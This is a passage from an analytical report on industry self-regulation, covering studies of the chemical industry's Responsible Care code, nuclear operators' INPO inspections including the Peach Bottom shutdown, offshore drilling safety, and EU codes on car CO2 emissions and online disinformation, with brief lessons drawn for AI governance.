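Before adjustment, members appear to have done better than other firms. In the 1990s, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent a year elsewhere. An association could publish those figures as proof that its code worked, even though members started with more pollution to cut. The regressions compare each plant with others of similar size, branch and past emissions, and the unfavorable finding depends on those adjustments being right. Two studies with different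 methods found no benefit, which supports this finding, although both rely on the same self-reported emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the code did least good at plants that were already fairly clean, while some of the dirtiest reduced their emissions. This fits the sociologists' expectation that peer pressure affects the worst performers most. But the estimated reduction was statistically significant for only about 1 percent of members' plants.

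### Fewer accidents under the same code

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US national commission recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether the code prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using records of 1,867 firms and 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that had killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Firms have to report such accidents.

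Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. To estimate how many members would have had without the code, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed something that affected whether a firm joined but didn't otherwise affect its accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to cut those emissions anyway gave up less by joining a code that asked for pollution cuts. They argue that this share has no direct effect on safety, because equipment that cleans exhaust air doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding. Their estimates for members' plants were as follows.

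| Accidents a year per 100 members' plants | Without the code | With the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents most closely related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The main result, in the first row, is a fall of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 69 percent. This is much better than any result in the pollution studies, but it is less certain, because the first two differences are significant only at the 10 percent level and the third is not significant.

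The middle row also conflicts with the first. It covers only the 212 of the 304 accidents that were explosions, fires, leaks or similar process failures, or in which inspectors found breaches of rules related to the code. Yet the model predicts that, without the code, there would have been more of these accidents than accidents of all kinds, which is impossible. The estimated size of the effect is therefore unreliable, even if its direction is right.

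Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate of the savings has a similar spread, from $180 million to $800 million a year. At their figure of $26 million in property damage per accident, the lower amount implies only about 0.7 fewer accidents per 100 plants. The instrument may also be flawed. If the air pollution law made managers pay more attention to their plants generally, the method would count accidents prevented by the law as prevented by the code.

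The result, if broadly right, contrasts with the one for pollution. The two authors' explanation is that firms pay for their own accidents. An accident destroys property, brings lawsuits and can raise insurance premiums, whereas cutting emissions that the law doesn't limit may earn a firm nothing. A plant can also become safer when its managers are attentive and its workers, who are the ones in danger, cooperate, while cutting pollution usually requires buying new equipment.

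Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because accidents also cost non-members money, and the study compares members with them. If self-interest were enough, both groups would have prevented the same accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that managers overlook dangers even when fixing them would save money. The code required chief executives to sign a safety report every year and face their peers at quarterly regional meetings, and it required plants to audit themselves. On this account, the code reminded firms of their own interests but did not get them to give anything up for the industry's sake, as reducing pollution would have required.

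This account fits some interviews from a 1995 study, described by Nash, in which Jennifer Howard and colleagues looked at 16 mid-sized members. Some firms said the code had changed little inside their plants, while others called it a new way of thinking. But all 16 had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals, and all demanded more of their distributors. Other companies did much of the work of meeting those demands, while the manufacturers benefited from a lower risk of their chemicals spilling on a highway.

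If the cost to the firm is what matters, the code should have clearly reduced fatal accidents, which are presumably among the most expensive. The estimate does point to a reduction, but there were only about 100 fatal accidents in 14 years, too few to be sure. Firms might also work harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions because accidents are harder to hide, and the studies can't separate this explanation from cost. A death brings inspectors and reporters to the plant, while few people notice that a factory's emissions are falling more slowly than they should.

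If a firm's effort depends on what it stands to lose, an AI developer is likely to work harder on pledges to protect its model from theft than on pledges to prevent harm to other people.

### External certification

King and Lenox concluded that the code needed informed outsiders who could check firms and impose penalties, as the government regulator backing the nuclear operators' institute could. The chemical association already offered an optional review, introduced in 1994, which about half its members had undergone by July 2000. The association hired a consultant to lead a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that the firm had a documented plan for events such as a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The firm owned the report and decided who could read it.

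In September 1999 two of the industry's customers, Ford and General Motors, announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent auditor.

In 2002 only 25 percent of Responsible Care went beyond regulation, down from 87 percent in the late 1980s, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Performance had leveled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognized or supported the program. Members argued hotly over external certification, partly because theirs was only one of 52 national associations whose members followed the code. The association nevertheless made certification mandatory from 2005.

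King, writing for Tuck School of Business, cites a federal government report that credits his research with Lenox for directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later evidence doesn't show that the program achieved it.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. It compared the change in members' accidents after certification became mandatory with the change among non-members over the same period, which removes trends that affected the whole industry. The difference was statistically insignificant for both the likelihood and the severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made a similar comparison of emissions from 821 plants over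 the same years and found no discernible effect on average.

An insignificant result does not prove that certification had no effect, particularly when serious accidents are so rare. Members also had several years' notice, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. If the code had already prevented most avoidable accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's figures suggest, certification had less left to achieve, though this explanation does not apply to pollution.

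The most likely explanation is that the code auditors had to certify required little beyond the law. If three-quarters of it merely repeated the law, certification mostly showed that a firm obeyed rules that also bound its competitors. An auditor can't fail a firm for missing a target that the code never set. External certification makes it harder to lie about compliance, but it changes conduct only if the code requires something that firms would not otherwise do.

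The program still runs and requires external audits. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* counts more than 150 participating companies in 2023 and credits the program with lowering injury rates and some emissions. Members' pollution also fell in the 1990s, but the studies that compared them with non-members in that period found no benefit from the code.

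### Codes that expelled members

King and Lenox recommended penalties as well as external checks. Lenox and Nash looked for the effect of penalties in a 2003 study of more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. They compared which firms joined the codes of four trade associations. According to Lenox, at least one code attracted the more polluting firms, while another attracted the cleaner ones. Unlike the less successful codes, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply.

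That is what the theory predicts, but Lenox rightly presents expulsion as a speculative explanation. The study covers thousands of firms but only four codes, which differed in their industries, customers and requirements as well as their penalties. Causation may also run the other way. A trade association depends on its members' dues, so it can afford to expel poor performers if it has only a few, but would lose much of its income if it had many.

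The chemical distributors' association, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, enforced its own code by suspending and expelling companies. It launched the code in 1991 and, as Nash recounts, suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline in July 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside review of their written policies. In 1998 the members voted to require visits by an outside auditor, and the association expelled nine more companies that refused. By April 2000 the auditor had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and pay for a second visit.

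Distributors accepted the compulsory audit because their suppliers were already auditing them. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the firms that handled their products, and each manufacturer did so in its own way. A single audit was less trouble than a dozen different ones. Some manufacturers also wanted to check more than a distributor's documents. A group of 18 paid for a further inspection of sites that handled particularly dangerous chemicals. Inspectors recorded how workers unloaded the trucks, and the manufacturers could read the report before signing or renewing a contract.

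Nash's evidence shows that the distributors' association enforced its rules, but not that its members spilled or polluted less, and she calls for studies of whether they did. It also shows why expulsion could be a stronger threat there than in Responsible Care. A manufacturer expelled from Responsible Care could still have benefited from much of the association's lobbying for the industry, whereas a distributor that refused inspection risked losing its chemical suppliers.

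## Peer inspection of nuclear plants in the United States

American nuclear operators have run their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since December 1979. It inspects every plant, grades what it finds and reports the results to the heads of all the other operators. The chemical industry's association, by contrast, relied for years on its members' own assessments. INPO is the strongest historical case for self-regulation, although much of its success was due to the regulator's backing.

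The utilities founded INPO after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main account of what followed, draws on well over one hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the accident, when each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". In Rees's account, the utilities united against the unsafe operators among them, whose next accident could harm them all. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes a *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* in which INPO likewise attributes the industry's support to a recognition that one utility's actions affect the rest.

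### Inspections, grades and insurance

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO for its 2011 report because it wanted a model for oil companies. At the time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. Inspectors avoided checklists and looked at how the plant trained people, corrected faults and learned from accidents elsewhere. They also watched operators work in a simulator.

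INPO pays industry salaries, so its inspectors can be as expert as the people they inspect, a level of expertise that government agencies struggle to match. The utilities cover its budget, $99 million in 2010, in proportion to the number of reactors they own. After an inspection, each plant documents how it will address the problems. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that INPO still works this way. Its inspectors, he says, record each serious gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and then work with the plant to close it.

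INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. According to the National Commission, about 40 percent of grades were 1s, 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s, which works out to seven to ten sites. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

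Peer inspection gets the attention of the executives who control spending. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lists the involvement of chief executives first among the reasons peer inspection works. Wallace, in a presentation for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recalls that some members challenged INPO in its first five years and that a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

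Better grades also lower a utility's insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to plants and interruptions to their power, and its staff may view the grades at INPO's office. The insurer also requires each operator to be active in INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No operator had left INPO by 2011, and the National Commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss removing the cover of any that did. The threat of losing cover probably matters more than the discount, since few companies could run a reactor without insurance.

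INPO has no legal authority over its members. The NRC licenses the plants and can fine their owners or close them, and INPO notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined this arrangement in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). NRC inspectors stationed at each plant could see INPO's reports there, and from August 1990 they had to read them. But they could not take copies or base regulatory action on the reports.

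### Peach Bottom

The shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-documented test of how INPO and the NRC worked together. Much of the detail comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president at the time forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later INPO inspected the plant again, sooner than normal, and gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives responded defensively, so he sent a special letter about their response. In April 1986 he met them privately to complain that operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods and had not been trained on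 similar errors at other plants.

The NRC was also losing patience. In its June 1986 assessment, it complained of sloppy work and defensive managers, and later that year its chairman met the chief executive privately. The company produced improvement plans in 1985 and 1986. INPO's inspectors returned in October 1986, saw some progress and raised the grade to 4.

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office was told that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and that managers either knew or should have known. On one occasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor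 operators dozed at the same time.

The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the regulator's documents suggest a different cause. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that the NRC acted after confirming the information about the sleeping operators. Stello was the NRC's senior staff official and had no obvious reason to leave INPO out. By the time of the shutdown, the plant had run for more than a year after INPO gave it the lowest grade. The NRC's findings also imply that operators were sleeping on duty by about the end of October 1986, the same month INPO's inspectors saw progress.

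INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It formed a panel of five people from the industry, at the chief executive's request, to advise on the recovery. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might win permission to restart, but the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. The executives maintained that the problems were confined to the plant, but Pate, the panel and the NRC held the executives responsible.

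In September INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized the company. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and the company relented. The records suggested that the misconduct was more widespread than the company had admitted.

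When Austin forwarded Pate's letter on January 29, 1988, he accepted responsibility on management's behalf but said the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, and the chief executive, Lee Everett, retired in April. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. NRC chairman Zech required substantial changes in personnel and procedures at every level of the company before the plant could restart.

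The NRC approved the restart in April 1989. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the company had retrained all its control room operators, including 24 who had worked there before the shutdown, and replaced the high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

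The power to close the plant was therefore a much bigger threat than the power to fine its owner. Two years of bad grades and private letters had produced improvement plans but left the same executives in charge. They lost their jobs only after the plant had stood idle for most of a year. INPO told the directors, with the authority of fellow operators, that new plans would fail under the same managers. The National Commission is probably right that the episode established INPO's power in the industry, but INPO was using leverage that the NRC had created.

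### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American reactors improved. Claims Journal reported that they ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by the late 2000s. The National Commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. The drop in emergency shutdowns is better evidence of safety than the increase in running time, because a plant can run more either because it is well maintained or because its managers postpone repairs.

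None of these figures isolates INPO's effect, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, control rooms were redesigned and operators gained experience. In the chemical industry, researchers could compare signers with other firms, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Rees's interviews can show how INPO changed the way managers worked, but not how many accidents it prevented. The National Commission concludes only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

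There is better evidence that the inspections were good. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar to the NRC's own special inspections of plant management, but more comprehensive. The NRC conducted ten of those inspections in 1981, then cut back to between three and six a year because INPO was evaluating plant management. But good inspections of management can miss faulty equipment. The feedwater system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed in the mid-1980s even though an NRC team had recently examined the plant's management. The NRC then switched to inspections that covered the hardware.

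In the 1990s, the campaign group Public Citizen obtained leaked documents that it described as INPO's confidential reports for 1992 and 1993, and compared them with the NRC's public reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO found, and 13 of the 35 problems that INPO found with training and qualification. The NRC replied that INPO looks at matters beyond the safety issues that the NRC regulates. Nobody outside Public Citizen could confirm that the documents were genuine. If they were, INPO was finding problems that the NRC missed or ignored, and the public was hearing about fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found.

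### Secret grades and an uncertain threat

INPO says it keeps its findings secret because utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. Its officials told GAO that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim to meet the legal minimum instead of doing better. This argument is plausible, although Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive even in private.

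Secrecy also left people living near Peach Bottom unaware that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in the lowest category, and it reduced what the NRC published. Over two years, the NRC issued about 180 public safety notices but decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry confidentially. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

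INPO's independence is another concern. The National Commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an industry-funded inspectorate can be impartial. INPO has also sided with the industry against the regulator. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* recounts how INPO accused NRC officials in the 1990s of intruding into plant management. The complaint may have been justified, but it was odd for a body devoted only to safety. At other times the two work closely together, as when they jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), and this cooperation makes their separate effects on safety still harder to distinguish.

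Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains instead that INPO is too cautious. He calls it bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and argues that it pursues safety without weighing the cost.

The threat of closure has not been consistent either. Another GAO review found that the NRC had closed five operating plants in 25 years while letting others with similar problems keep running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts Peach Bottom with a 2007 case of sleeping staff, which the NRC treated far more leniently.

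### The offshore oil industry's copy

INPO had favorable conditions. The twenty-six chief executives could meet in one room, and their companies mostly sold power in separate territories, so lending a competent manager to a struggling plant did not mean helping a competitor. An accident at any plant could discredit them all. It could also cost them money directly, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if one of them has a major accident. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, argues that this gave operators a reason to monitor one another. Operators also faced a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant.

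After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the oil industry tried a similar approach but did not meet all of these conditions. The National Commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, alongside stronger regulation. One of the commission's co-chairs had already suggested sharing the institute's evaluations with insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had opposed safety rules. But the American Petroleum Institute created the new body, the Center for Offshore Safety, itself.

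| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 26 utilities at fixed sites | Many firms of all sizes, with rigs that move |
| Competition | Mostly separate customers | Rivals with technology to protect |
| Accident at one firm | Harms the reputation of all, and all may have to pay | Harms the reputation of all |
| Government's power | Can close a plant | Controls access to the seabed |
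| Safety body | Separate from the industry's lobby | Created by the industry's lobby |
| Membership | In effect a condition of insurance | Voluntary |

The results were disappointing. A later report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent safety organization with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the Center from the lobby and making membership compulsory, WorkBoat reported. In 2023 the Academies found little evidence that the industry was working collectively on its safety culture, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*. The Academies also found improvements since 2010, including equipment for capping deepwater wells, but several of the main ones, such as a new safety regulator and mandatory safety management systems, came from government.

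Offshore oil had a shared reputation to protect, plenty of money and a government that could deny companies the right to drill, so those conditions were not enough. Several other conditions were missing at once, so the comparison can't establish which mattered most. The number of firms may matter less than it seems, since Rees found that the nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. The lack of compulsory membership is a more likely explanation. The government could have made membership a condition of offshore leases, as the National Commission suggested, but it was still optional when the Academies recommended making it compulsory. Insurance would probably have been a weaker tool than in nuclear power, because a company as rich as BP can pay for much of a disaster itself.

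INPO has also attracted interest as a precedent for AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation for recommendations to AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. The most prominent American proposals of 2026 instead followed the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which brokerage firms govern themselves under federal supervision. Lawfare traces the idea from an article it published in April to endorsements by Google and the head of Google DeepMind that summer. A body like FINRA has binding, government-approved rules, whereas INPO relies on peer pressure, insurance and the NRC. Binding rules may be the safer choice for AI developers, which are few but compete for the same customers.

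## Two European voluntary codes that were later tied to law

The European Union has twice backed an industry's voluntary promise with law. Carmakers promised in 1998 to reduce the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars, and in 2009 the EU replaced their promise with binding limits for each manufacturer. Online platforms adopted a code against disinformation in 2018. In 2025 the EU linked that code to its main law on online services, but platforms can still choose which parts to sign. Researchers can compare the same companies before and after each change, although fuel prices, taxes and politics were changing too.

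### A target that no single carmaker owed

In 1996 EU leaders and the European Parliament set a goal of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometer for the average new car by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, according to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) committed its members to a weaker target, an average of 140 g/km by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009.

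According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to emission rules, ACEA's target was 25 percent below the 1995 average of 186 g/km, with an intermediate range of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003. Individual members also had to introduce models emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000. The commitment was far more precise than anything in Responsible Care because it had a number, a deadline and an official test, and the EU monitored the average.

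But the members had committed to the 140 g/km target only "collectively", as CORDIS's *Curb pollution from cars says Commission* reports. Makers of small cars, such as Fiat, started much closer to the target than makers of heavy ones, such as Daimler, and the collective target did not specify who should make the cuts. If a company with a tenth of the sales stayed at 186 g/km while all the others reached 140, the average would be 144.6 g/km. The association would narrowly miss its target, and the company would save a lot of money. A company of the same size that cut its own average by an extra 10 g/km would pay the whole cost but lower the collective average by only 1 g/km.

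Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* describes a steep fall in emissions in the late 1990s and hardly any improvement after 2001. An unnamed EU official told the magazine to expect between 145 and 148 g/km in 2008. The actual average was higher, at 153.5 g/km, down from 158.7 g/km in 2007, according to a European Parliament summary of the official monitoring.

The average therefore fell by about 2.3 g/km a year between 1995 and 2007, but meeting the target required about 3.5. In 2008 it was still 13.5 g/km above the target, having fallen by roughly 70 percent of the promised amount. The 2008 figure covers all new cars, not just those made by ACEA's members. It also omits a correction of 0.7 percent, or only about 1 g/km, that the Commission had previously applied because the test changed after the carmakers made their promises.

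The pledge also cannot be credited with the whole reduction. A Council of the EU document explains that it was one part of a strategy that also included better information for car buyers and tax measures favoring efficient cars. Carmakers would probably have improved their engines somewhat anyway, and the three pledges covered nearly the whole market, so there was no obvious group of non-signers to compare them with.

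The largest drop since monitoring began, 5.2 g/km, came in 2008. The Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose binding limits. The timing fits the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms do more voluntarily when they face the threat of a law. But oil was also very expensive in 2008, and the economic crisis began that year. According to the European Parliament summary, the crisis may have contributed to the drop, but there was no substantial shift to smaller cars.

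### Limits and fines for each manufacturer

The Commission's stated reason for turning to law was that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 g/km in 2012 without further measures. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) acknowledges that carmakers had made progress towards 140 g/km. The new law aimed for 130 g/km through better vehicle technology, and gave each manufacturer a target based on the weight of its cars. The formula for 2012 to 2015 was

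target in g/km = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

where M is the mass of the car in kilograms. A car of 1,372 kg had a target of 130 g/km, and one that weighed 200 kg more had a target of about 139. A manufacturer had to bring the average emissions of its cars down to the average of their targets. This spared makers of heavy cars from having to match Fiat, but it also weakened the incentive to make cars lighter, since removing 100 kg tightened the target by 4.6 g/km.

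The limit applied to 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. According to a European Parliament summary, a manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay 5 euros per car for the first gram over, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each further gram. From 2019, every gram cost 95 euros. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 4 g/km would have owed 140 million euros in 2015 and 380 million in 2019.

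Each year the Commission confirms every manufacturer's emissions and target, and it fines each one that misses its target through a decision addressed to that manufacturer, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 20 December 2011* (2011). The Commission also had to publish which manufacturers succeeded and which failed, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. Companies could still form a pool to meet a target jointly, but unlike under the 1998 agreement, the pool's manager had to pay if the pool missed its target.

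By 2015 the official average was about 120 g/km, according to the European Environment Agency, well below the law's target of 130. It had fallen by nearly 5 g/km a year since 2008, about twice as fast as between 1995 and 2007. Expensive fuel can't be the whole explanation, because the average kept falling after oil prices collapsed in 2014. Taxes are harder to rule out, because several governments based car taxes on the official CO2 figure. This gave buyers a reason to choose cars with low ratings and manufacturers a second reason to produce them.

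A bigger problem is that the law counted only emissions in the official laboratory test, so carmakers earned full credit for reductions that did not occur on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42 percent more in 2015. The official average fell by about 30 percent between those years, from roughly 170 g/km, but if these estimates are right, emissions on the road fell by only about 8 percent.

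The regulation was therefore more effective than the pledge at getting carmakers to meet a numerical target. Its effect on actual pollution is much less certain, and basing fines on test results made it more profitable to game the test.

### A disinformation code with optional parts

The platforms' code began with weaker promises. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes the code as the first of its kind, a set of standards that the industry agreed for itself in 2018. Advertisers joined only through their trade associations, so, as with the carmakers, no individual company was bound by the promise. In early comments published by EUbusiness, the Commission noted that no individual company had signed on the advertisers' side and urged brands to commit themselves.

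In 2020 the European Commission reviewed the code and found that platforms applied it inconsistently and that it lacked common indicators for judging them. In 2021 it asked for stronger commitments, and in 2022 the signers produced a much more detailed code, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. The new code called for specific information from platforms on each. But the Commission's *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* shows that signers could decide which commitments to take on, so one company's signature could cover far more than another's.

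Companies gave incomplete answers even when the questions were more detailed. Nine academics examined the first reports under the new code, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. According to The Journal, the academics judged 55 percent of the written answers and 64 percent of the numerical ones missing or incomplete. Only the section on political advertising earned a grade of "adequate".

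Twitter's report was among the worst. According to EU Reporter, Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that it lagged behind the others and that she expected a more serious commitment. Public criticism exposed a signer that was doing little, but Twitter responded by leaving the code in May 2023. The Verge Today reports a later comparison by the company TrustLab, which found that X, as Twitter had become, had the highest relative engagement with false content of the platforms studied, although TikTok, YouTube and Facebook had more in absolute terms. The comparison describes X after it left the code and doesn't establish whether leaving made it worse.

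### Commitments dropped before the audits began

X still had to obey the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The EU had intended from the start to bring the 2022 code under this law, and the signers formally asked for that in October 2024. The Commission agreed on February 13, 2025, effective July 1. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also combines optional signing with a binding law.

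Signers gained from this because full adherence to the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce the risk of disinformation, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses integration of voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*. In return, independent auditors would check each year whether signers kept their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that a platform with a negative audit has one month to deal with the auditor's recommendations. It can decline a commitment, but should then be able to show that its alternative works at least as well.

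On January 22, 2025, three weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published the platforms' revised choices. The platforms had dropped 31 percent of the measures they signed up to in 2022. This table combines Democracy Reporting International's totals with the counts of fact-checking measures in its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025).

| Service | All measures, 2022 | All measures, 2025 | Fact-checking measures, 2022 | Fact-checking measures, 2025 |
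|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | 11 | 0 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 11 | 8 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | 11 | 0 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | 9 | 0 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | 11 | 9 |

Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, also cut more than half of the measures for its Bing search engine and its advertising business. Across all the platforms, support for fact-checkers fell by 64 percent and support for researchers by 52 percent. Every platform abandoned a commitment to help fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data. The platforms kept most of the measures for running the code itself, such as maintaining its website and attending its task force. They also kept nearly all their measures against fake accounts and other manipulation, even though these take work.

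Their explanations were weak. LinkedIn called fact-checking disproportionate to its risks, although its risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high. Google said it had other ways to help users judge accuracy but did not list them in the document. TikTok kept some of its commitments to fact-checkers only on condition that similar platforms did the same, so one rival's withdrawal could release TikTok too. Meta had already warned that it might change its position.

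The platforms may have signed because the promises were easy to make and left because audits were approaching. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" for some of its withdrawals and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. But the political climate also changed that month, as a new US administration hostile to European regulation took office and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of fact-checking programs in the United States. If politics had been the only cause, Meta should have made some of the deepest cuts, but Facebook and Instagram dropped only about 15 percent of their measures and kept most of those on fact-checking. Microsoft cut the most.

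Google and TikTok gave a separate explanation for the measures on political advertising, saying that these no longer applied because the firms did not accept political advertisements. Google said it had banned them because of a forthcoming EU law on political advertising. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban also needs to be enforced, and that political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

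Dropping a commitment openly is different from shirking, since outsiders can see which promises remain. It may even make a signature more honest. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the fact-checkers' network EFCSN accuses some platforms of abandoning commitments they had already ignored for years, and objects that they still present themselves as signatories. The code's website lists 42 signatories, including Google and Microsoft, but the names alone don't show that neither company promises anything about fact-checking. EFCSN also found that Google reported itself as "not subscribed" to fact-checking measures for a period when it was still signed up to most of them.

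The carmakers had no such option, because the 2009 regulation covered every large manufacturer, whether or not it had made a promise. The DSA also covers every very large platform, but what counts as meeting its general duty to reduce risks is much more open to dispute than whether a carmaker has met a CO2 limit in grams per kilometre.

### Audits and fines since July 2025

*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, provides the best independent evidence on compliance. It compares the platforms' own reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, and rates Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok on cooperating with fact-checkers, using their work and giving them data. No company scored better than "partial" on any measure, and Microsoft scored "low" on all three. Fact-checkers often could not find out whether a platform had acted on their work. They generally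 rated their partnerships with Meta and Google as good or fair and those with TikTok as poor, though only four respondents had an agreement with TikTok. These results suggest weak compliance, but the study does not measure whether compliance changed when the code gained legal force.

The first reports under the new arrangement, covering the second half of 2025, appeared in March 2026, and more followed in September. In the later set, Meta said it had removed 5,455,002 advertisements in six months. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) points out that Meta attributed only 67,225 of these, about 1 percent, to breaches of its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behavior. The total also does not show how much Meta missed. With a full year of reports available, the Commission planned to question the large platforms about their commitments but had not set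 a date.

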